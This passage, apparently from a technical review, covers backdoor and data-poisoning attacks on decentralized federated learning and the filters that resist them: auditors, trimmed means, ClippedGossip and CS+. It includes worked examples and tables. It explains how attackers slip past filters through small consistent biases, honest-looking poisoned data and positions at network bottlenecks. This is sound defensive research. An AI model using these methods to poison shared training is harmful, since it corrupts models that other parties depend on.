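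The diameter would also matter little after 15 rounds. Even with a diameter of 5, the backdoor would reach every device by round 6 and have nine more rounds to build up. Its success rate after round 15 depends more on how much weight clean devices give to compromised ones.

The positions of the compromised devices are a more plausible reason. If the experimenters chose them at random, most of the compromised devices in the hub-dominated network had few links. This would fit Gabrielli and Tolomei's results for random placement. The hub-dominated network was the most vulnerable in the tests by Syros and colleagues, but there the compromised devices were on the hubs.

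### Four auditing devices

Based on the diffusion model, defences may be best placed where they interrupt the most routes. In Pan and Tang's defence, only 4 of the 20 devices check what their neighbours send. Each of these auditors tests its neighbours' models on secret inputs, such as random words or checkerboard images. Signs of a backdoor include a very confident answer to a meaningless input, an answer that changes abruptly after a small disturbance, and a few internal units that respond far more strongly than the rest. The auditor keeps a trust score for each neighbour and averages only the models from neighbours whose scores are above a threshold.

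The other clean devices don't check anything. They give a weight of 0.5 to their own parameters, 0.45 to auditing neighbours and 0.05 to all other neighbours together. These weights alone protect them considerably. With λ = 0.3, if a clean device averages evenly with a compromised one, its backdoor settles at 54 per cent of the strength in the compromised device. If it gives the compromised device a weight of 0.05 and its auditing neighbours stay free of the backdoor, the figure is 5.4 per cent.

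The protection depends on every clean device having an auditor as a neighbour. In the hub-dominated network, Pan and Tang favoured devices with many links or on many short paths, and added an auditor only if it covered devices that had none yet. In the random-regular network, where all devices have equally many links, they considered only how many uncovered devices each new auditor would cover. If every device has four links, four auditors can cover all 20 devices only if their neighbourhoods don't overlap. Four auditors placed at random would leave an average of 28 per cent of devices neither auditors themselves nor linked to one.

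The next table compares attack success rates for the two ways of placing auditors, again in per cent with standard deviations over three runs.

| Task and network | Compromised devices | Auditors placed at random | Auditors placed by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, hub-dominated | 10% | 24.3 (9.9) | 3.1 (2.7) |
| | 20% | 27.1 (6.5) | 8.9 (5.7) |
| | 30% | 28.8 (8.9) | 9.9 (7.6) |
| Text, random-regular | 10% | 14.1 (5.1) | 8.4 (1.5) |
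| | 20% | 21.6 (6.7) | 12.6 (8.1) |
| | 30% | 26.9 (11.6) | 19.3 (5.2) |
| Traffic signs, hub-dominated | 10% | 5.7 (4.7) | 3.4 (1.4) |
| | 20% | 6.9 (1.9) | 1.8 (1.5) |
| | 30% | 12.7 (7.8) | 4.1 (2.5) |
| Traffic signs, random-regular | 10% | 4.1 (5.2) | 4.9 (6.8) |
| | 20% | 4.7 (5.4) | 7.9 (4.9) |
| | 30% | 11.1 (10.3) | 5.0 (5.7) |

Even randomly placed auditors greatly reduced the backdoor's success in every case. Compared with plain averaging, either placement lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by at most 3.2 percentage points for text and raised it for traffic signs.

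Choosing the positions clearly mattered for text in the hub-dominated network, lowering the success rate by another 18 to 21 points. In the random-regular networks, the evidence that it mattered is weak. For text with 30 per cent of devices compromised, the difference of 7.6 points is about the size of its standard error. For traffic signs, random placement did slightly better in two of the three cases. This is roughly as expected, because a random-regular network has no hubs for random placement to miss.

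Part of the advantage in hub-dominated networks may come from keeping attackers away from the hubs. The auditors have to be honest, so a hub that serves as an auditor can't be compromised. An operator whose hubs are already compromised wouldn't get this benefit. The experimenters also required every defending device to have fewer compromised neighbours than half its total number of neighbours, rounded up. An auditor with two neighbours therefore couldn't have any compromised ones, although an attacker in a real network might compromise both.

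The lowest success rates may be close to what a model without a backdoor would show. In the text task, the attack made the model label conclusions as background, and a classifier with about 70 per cent accuracy will sometimes make this mistake anyway. Without the rate for an unattacked model, it isn't clear whether a result of 3 or 9 per cent means that some of the backdoor remains.

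## Clean devices that trim or clip what their neighbours send

A clean device that trims or clips compares the parameters it receives with each other, or with its own, and limits those that stand out. It needs no test inputs, unlike the auditing devices in Pan and Tang's defence, which test every received model on secret inputs.

Suppose a device has five equally weighted neighbours and receives 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 from four clean ones and 9 from a compromised one. The four clean values average 1.05, but the mean of all five is 2.64, more than twice the largest clean value. The trimmed mean drops the 0.9 and the 9 and gives 1.1. Clipping to the range from 0.9 to 1.2 turns the 9 into 1.2, and the mean is then 1.08.

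### Trimming and clipping at one device

Jung writes both filters as a function that the device applies to each received value before averaging. For trimming, the function replaces values outside the accepted range with 0 and scales up the others, by 5/3 in this example, to make up for the missing ones. The rest of the local update stays the same. If the device's own data average 1.0 and αdᵢ is 1, the update gives 1.82 with the plain mean and 1.05 with the trimmed mean.

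Jung suggests setting the thresholds from the sorted values, so that only a few neighbours' values fall outside them. Fixed thresholds would soon be wrong, because the parameters change during training.

The table shows what the attacker can achieve by changing the fifth value, if the device always drops one value at each end.

| Value from the compromised neighbour | Mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
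| 1,000 | 200.84 | 1.10 |
| 9 | 2.64 | 1.10 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| −9 | −0.96 | 1.00 |

The trimmed mean stays between 1.0 and 1.1 however extreme the attacker's value is. But a value of 1.2 moves it as far as 1,000 does, and moves it farther from the clean average than it moves the plain mean. Trimming therefore protects the device from large corruptions but lets small ones have slightly more effect.

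Trimming also requires a guess at how many neighbours are compromised. If a sixth neighbour also sends 9 and the device drops only one value at each end, the trimmed mean rises to 3.08. Dropping two at each end lowers it to 1.15, but also discards the values from two of the four clean neighbours.

### Small biases over two hops

This device, B, has a neighbour, C, with no compromised neighbours of its own. C receives B's value, along with 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3 from other clean devices. To isolate the effect of the filter, this example assumes that B and C each simply adopt their trimmed mean.

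If the compromised neighbour had sent an honest 1.0, B would have computed 1.033. The attack raises this by 0.067, to 1.1. In both cases B's value is in the middle of those C receives, so C keeps it and C's own value shifts by 0.022. With plain averaging, B's value would have shifted by 1.6 and C's by 0.32.

All of this improvement comes from B's filter. C passes a third of B's shift into its own value. A plain mean would pass only a fifth, because trimming leaves fewer values and so gives each one more weight. With the median, B and C would each shift by 0.1. B is a clean device that followed the rule correctly, so there is no reason for C to reject its value.

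A small bias can also build up over time. Suppose four clean devices and a compromised one are all linked to each other, and training noise puts the clean values 0.05 and 0.15 above and below a common value in every round. If the compromised value is always at or above the highest clean value, the trimmed mean is 0.05 too high each time. If clean data pull the parameter back, the error soon stops growing. If they don't, as with parameters that respond only to a backdoor trigger, the parameter moves by 5 over 100 rounds, even though no extreme value passes through a filter.

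In a large model, the attacker can bias many parameters this way at once. A bias of 0.05 in each of a million parameters adds up to a vector of length 50. The "Little Is Enough" attack works this way. An attacker who can change only data has less control over each parameter, but a compromised device that trains on the same bad examples every round still pushes in a consistent direction.

One remedy is to make clean devices more alike. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022), each device trains with momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. This removes some of the noise, so the clean values lie closer together and a bias is harder to hide.

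### Too few neighbours to outvote an attacker

In the chain of three devices, devices 2 and 3 have too few neighbours for trimming or taking the median to exclude a bad value. Device 3 receives parameters only from device 2, so trimming the highest and lowest values leaves nothing, and the median is device 2's value unchanged. Device 2 has one compromised neighbour and one clean one, and the median of two values is their mean, so the compromised neighbour still affects the result.

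A device that drops the F highest and F lowest values it receives needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours to have any left. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) studies a rule that also uses the device's own value. The device discards the F highest of the received values above its own and the F lowest of those below, or all the values on a side that has fewer than F. It averages the rest with its own value and then takes a training step.

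They prove that if a device has at least 2F + 1 neighbours, of which at most F are compromised, every value it keeps lies between two clean values. The device keeps a high compromised value only if the device's own value is higher or at least F other received values are higher. At most F − 1 of those others can be compromised, so at least one is clean. The same argument applies to low values. The filtered average is therefore always a weighted average of clean values, even when the device keeps a compromised value.

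For example, suppose five devices, all linked to each other, train a shared one-number model with a very low learning rate. Their data average 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and, on the corrupted device, 9. Under plain averaging, the model settles at 2.64. With the filter and F = 1, the devices with the highest and lowest data lose their influence, and the model settles at the trimmed mean, 1.1. The model stays within the clean range, but the attack has removed the influence of the clean device whose data average 0.9.

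An attacker who can send any value can also prevent the model from settling. If the compromised device sends 9 for a long time, the clean devices approach 1.1, and if it then sends −9, they drift towards 1.0. The filter keeps the result within the range of the clean devices' own best values, but *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) points out that it doesn't guarantee convergence to a constant. Corrupting the data once and leaving them unchanged would not cause this movement.

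### Groups with too few links between them

Devices with many neighbours can still fail to agree if too few of those neighbours are outside their own group. Suppose there are two groups of ten devices, and each device is linked to every other device in its group and to one partner in the other group. Every device in the first group has the value 0, and every device in the second has the value 1. With F = 1, each device receives a single value that differs from its own and discards it. The groups never agree, even though every device has ten neighbours and none is compromised.

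This network is very well connected by the usual measure. Its connectivity, the smallest number of devices whose removal would split it, is 10. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, note that devices can withstand F compromised ones if the connectivity is at least 2F + 1, which here would allow four. But the methods that achieve this need information about the wider network, such as the separate routes between devices, whereas a filter uses only what the neighbours send.

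LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a different measure. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate, non-empty groups of devices, at least one group contains a device with at least r neighbours outside that group. The network above is only 1-robust, because no device has more than one neighbour in the other group. A chain or a ring is also only 1-robust. A network of five devices that are all linked to each other is 3-robust, because the smaller of any two groups has at most two members, and each member has at least three neighbours outside its group.

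Sundaram and Gharesifard use this measure in their guarantee for training. If the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no clean device has more than F compromised neighbours, the differences between clean devices disappear as the learning rate falls to zero. This holds even if a compromised device sends different values to different neighbours. If the learning rate also falls slowly enough, the clean devices end up within the range of their individual best values.

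The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Sundaram and Gharesifard give an example of a network that is only 2-robust but still reaches agreement if any one device is compromised, as long as that device sends the same value to all its neighbours. For attackers of this kind, they use a finer measure that also counts how many devices in the two groups have enough neighbours outside their own group.

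A network's robustness can't exceed half its number of devices, rounded up, because when the network is split into two halves, no device has more neighbours in the other half than that. Tolerating one compromised neighbour per device with this guarantee therefore requires at least five devices, and tolerating two requires at least nine. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* looks for networks that reach the highest possible robustness with as few links as possible, which would reduce communication.

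That 2025 paper builds on the filter LeBlanc and colleagues proposed, so the resulting networks suit devices that know only their own neighbours.

Hub-dominated networks can also be robust. If a new device joins an r-robust network with at least r links, the network stays r-robust, whichever devices the new device links to. For example, a network that starts with five devices all linked to each other stays 3-robust if each new device adds three links. LeBlanc and colleagues show that this result covers networks in which new devices tend to link to well-connected ones. With the filter, even a compromised hub does limited harm, because it sends each neighbour only one bad value. In the networks that Sabella and colleagues simulated, each new device had only one link, so those networks would not have this protection.

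### A corrupted device that looks honest

Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that if a method always finds the exact optimum of the combined loss when no device is compromised, a single attacker can steer it to any result without being detected. A filter that prevents this must therefore sometimes miss the optimum, even when there is no attacker.

Suppose again that four clean devices have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the attacker wants the shared model to settle at 3. The attacker sets the fifth device's data to 10.8, which makes the average of all five 3. The device then follows the training rule correctly. An honest device with an unusual reading of 10.8 would send the same messages, and 3 would then be the right answer. A method that returns 3 for the honest device must therefore also return 3 for the attacker.

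The filter returns 1.1 whether the fifth device is compromised or honest, but this is a good answer only if the device is compromised. Unlike many results about attackers who send arbitrary messages, this one applies fully to data poisoning, because the attacker only has to replace the local loss.

The proof assumes that an honest device could have almost any convex loss. An operator who knows more about the data can limit the damage. For example, if readings above 2 are impossible and devices reject them, the attacker can raise the plain average to at most 1.24.

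### Clipping around a device's own value

Trimming discards a value completely, so a device with a single link to another group may lose all contact with it. ClippedGossip, the method that He and colleagues propose, lets part of every value through. Device i computes

new xᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ))

Here xⱼ is the parameter vector that device j sends after its own training step, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight in the mixing matrix. If the difference between the two devices' parameters is longer than τᵢ, the clip function shortens it to τᵢ. Suppose a device has the value 1.0 and receives 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 9. It gives all five values equal weight and uses τ = 0.2. The differences are −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 8, and clipping reduces the 8 to 0.2. The new value is 1.0 + 0.4/5 = 1.08.

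How well this works depends on two quantities. The first, δ, is the largest total weight that any clean device gives to compromised neighbours. The share of devices that are compromised doesn't matter in itself, since one compromised device with heavy links everywhere can do more harm than many with weak links. The second, γ, is the spectral gap of the network of clean devices alone, which describes how quickly they average out their differences.

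He and colleagues prove that one round multiplies the typical difference between clean devices by at most 1 − γ + c√δ, where c is a constant. Averaging with clean neighbours shrinks the differences, but compromised neighbours can increase them again, so the bound doesn't guarantee that they shrink if γ is smaller than c√δ. When δ is small enough compared with γ², the error remaining after training is proportional to δζ²/γ², where ζ² measures how much the clean devices' gradients differ. This error vanishes if all clean devices have the same data distribution.

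Large, sparse networks are very fragile because the tolerable weight of compromised neighbours scales with γ². In the earlier examples, doubling a ring from 16 to 32 devices reduced the gap to about a quarter, so if clean devices form such a ring, the tolerable weight falls to roughly a sixteenth. In simulations of averaging without training, the error of ClippedGossip grew almost linearly with δ/γ², while the trimmed mean and the median had large errors even when δ was small and γ was large.

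On some networks, every method fails. He and colleagues consider two groups of devices, with every device linked to all the others in its group. A single link joins the two groups, and a compromised device has one link to each. Suppose each group has ten devices and every device in the first group has the value 0.

- In one case, everyone in the second group also has the value 0, and the compromised device imitates a third group whose members all have the value 1. The correct average is 0.
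- In the other case, everyone in the second group has the value 1, and the compromised device imitates a group whose members all have the value 0. The correct average is 0.5.

In both cases, the first group sees one link to a group at 0 and one to a group at 1, so any answer it gives is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the cases. The attacker controls only 2 of the network's 93 links. The attacker has to invent a whole group's messages, so a device that follows the training rule on bad data couldn't carry out this attack.

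As a remedy, He and colleagues recommend adding random links. In one of their two-group networks, one extra link between the groups raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. By the formula above, that would reduce the remaining error by about 70 per cent. But extra links help only if they don't also give compromised devices more weight.

### How many compromised neighbours are too many

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) gives a more precise limit. It requires a round of filtering to bring the clean devices' parameters closer, on average, to their average before the round. Let b be the largest total weight of compromised neighbours at any clean device, and let λ₂ be the second smallest eigenvalue of the clean devices' graph Laplacian, which measures how tightly connected a cluster is in Jung's bound. If 2b is at least λ₂, no method can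 guarantee this improvement on every network with these values.

An example shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose the clean devices form two groups, all links have weight 1, and each device has k links to the other group. If the devices within each group are tightly linked, λ₂ is 2k. A device in the first group has the value 0, and its k clean neighbours in the other group have the value 1. If it also has k compromised neighbours, they can send −1. The values don't show which of the two sets is honest, so the device has no basis for choosing whether to move up or down. Here b equals k, so 2b equals λ₂. More clean neighbours in its own group wouldn't help, because they have the same value as the device.

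Gaucher and colleagues propose a practical rule, CS₊, that also clips the differences from a device's own parameters. When all weights are 1, it sets the threshold to the length of the 2b-th largest difference. In the example with the values 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 9, b is 1, so the threshold is the second largest difference, 0.2, as used above. The table compares the conditions under which each rule is guaranteed to work. Its last column applies to a network in which all devices are linked with equal weights.

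| Rule | Condition | Compromised share tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any method | 2b < λ₂ | less than 1/3 |
| CS₊ | 4b < λ₂ | less than 1/5 |
| Dropping the b largest differences | 8b < λ₂ | less than 1/9 |

CS₊ thus comes within a factor of two of the limit. Clipping could reach the limit if devices knew which neighbours were honest, but it is an open question whether any rule can do so without this knowledge. The guarantee for ClippedGossip also depends on a threshold that can't be set without it. In their experiments, He and colleagues set the threshold from the distances to a device's closest neighbours, which worked well but has no proven guarantee.

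For two groups of ten clean devices with one link between them, λ₂ is 0.17, far too low for a guarantee against even one compromised neighbour of weight 1. If every device has one link to the other group, λ₂ is 2, still too low. With two links each, λ₂ is 4, so a guarantee is possible in principle, but CS₊ doesn't provide one. With three links each, λ₂ is 6, which is enough for CS₊.

Gaucher and colleagues prove only that when 2b reaches λ₂, filtering fails on some network with those values, not on all of them. A condition based on another property might show that a particular network can tolerate more than this limit allows. For example, CS₊ has no guarantee for five fully linked devices with one compromised, because the compromised share is exactly a fifth. The trimming rule of Sundaram and Gharesifard has a guarantee in this case, but their proof covers only models with a single parameter.

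Keeping the result among the clean devices' parameter vectors is much harder in models with many parameters. With repeated exchanges, it can require at least (p + 2)f + 1 devices for p parameters and f compromised devices, or more than a million devices for a model with a million parameters. Gaucher and colleagues avoid needing so many devices by requiring only that the average distance shrink. The result can then lie outside the clean devices' range, and bias can accumulate over repeated filtering. A single round always reduces the total error if the condition holds, but many rounds may increase it if γ is small, even as the clean devices come to agree.

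The location of the compromised devices affects both sides of the condition. Spreading them out keeps b low at each clean device, while placing them where groups of devices connect can lower λ₂ by removing the clean connections between those groups. A condition that holds for one choice of compromised devices therefore may not hold for another.

### Tests with altered parameters and with altered data

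Gaucher and colleagues tested their rule with an attack in which compromised devices push two groups of clean devices in opposite directions. The groups are poorly connected to each other, and the attack identifies them from the signs of the entries in the eigenvector for λ₂. On handwritten digits, this attack disrupted ClippedGossip and two trimming methods more than earlier attacks did, while CS₊ remained highly resilient. The clean devices' network had a λ₂ of 16, so with weights of 1 the guarantee for CS₊ covers up to three compromised neighbours per device.

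All four attacks in these experiments alter the parameters that devices send. These attacks help find a filter's weak points, but an attacker who can only corrupt data cannot directly make the models in two parts of a network diverge. The results may therefore overstate the harm from data poisoning.

He and colleagues included label flipping, which changes only data, among their attacks. They trained on handwritten digits in two networks with nine or ten clean devices, each holding different data, and two compromised ones. ClippedGossip performed consistently well under all the attacks. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all received parameter vectors, came second. Both networks were much better connected than two groups joined by a single link, so these tests provide little evidence about label flipping in networks where filters struggle most.

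In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Peng, Li and colleagues used pure data poisoning by changing labels, which did little harm even without a filter. The backdoor that Gabrielli and Tolomei tested against BALANCE was close to pure data poisoning, and it got past the filter when the compromised devices were in well-chosen positions.

### When the unusual device is honest

A robust rule at a server can be less accurate than the plain mean because it discards updates from honest clients with unusual data. The problem is worse in a sparse network, where a device may have only one neighbour with a certain kind of data. For example, if five inland weather stations have only one neighbour that has recorded sea fog, a station on the coast, each of them may discard the coastal station's parameters even though they would have helped.

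He and colleagues measured this effect without any attackers. They used two fully linked groups joined by one link, and gave one group images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other group images of 5 to 9. The geometric median, the trimmed mean and MOZI, which selects neighbours whose models perform well on the device's own data, all stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy. The first group had learned its own five digits and almost nothing about the others. The device at the end of the link received one model from the other group and many from its own, so the filters treated the only source of information about the missing digits as an outlier. ClippedGossip came close to the accuracy of plain averaging.

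The filters also kept the groups apart when their data were similar. In a CIFAR-10 test of the trimmed mean and the geometric median, the average model within each group was more than 80 per cent accurate, but the average over both groups was less than 30 per cent accurate. The groups had found different solutions, and averaging two good neural networks with very different parameters can produce a bad one. The split does no harm if each group keeps its own model, but it prevents the groups from training a good shared one.

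Adding a second link between the groups didn't help these filters with the divided digits, because one or two unusual models are still outliers. He and colleagues also tried bucketing, in which a device randomly divides the models it receives into small sets, averages each set and then filters the averages. This mixes a model from the other group with ordinary ones before filtering, so it looks less unusual. Bucketing alone lifted the trimmed mean above 50 per cent but barely helped the other two filters. With both bucketing and a second link, all three exceeded 50 per cent.

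Mixing also makes a compromised model look less unusual, and clipping lets through part of what a compromised device sends. If a compromised device holds its group's only link to a second group, the second group has no independent source to check that device against. The second group's filters either let in some of the corruption or block the link and lose the first group's data.
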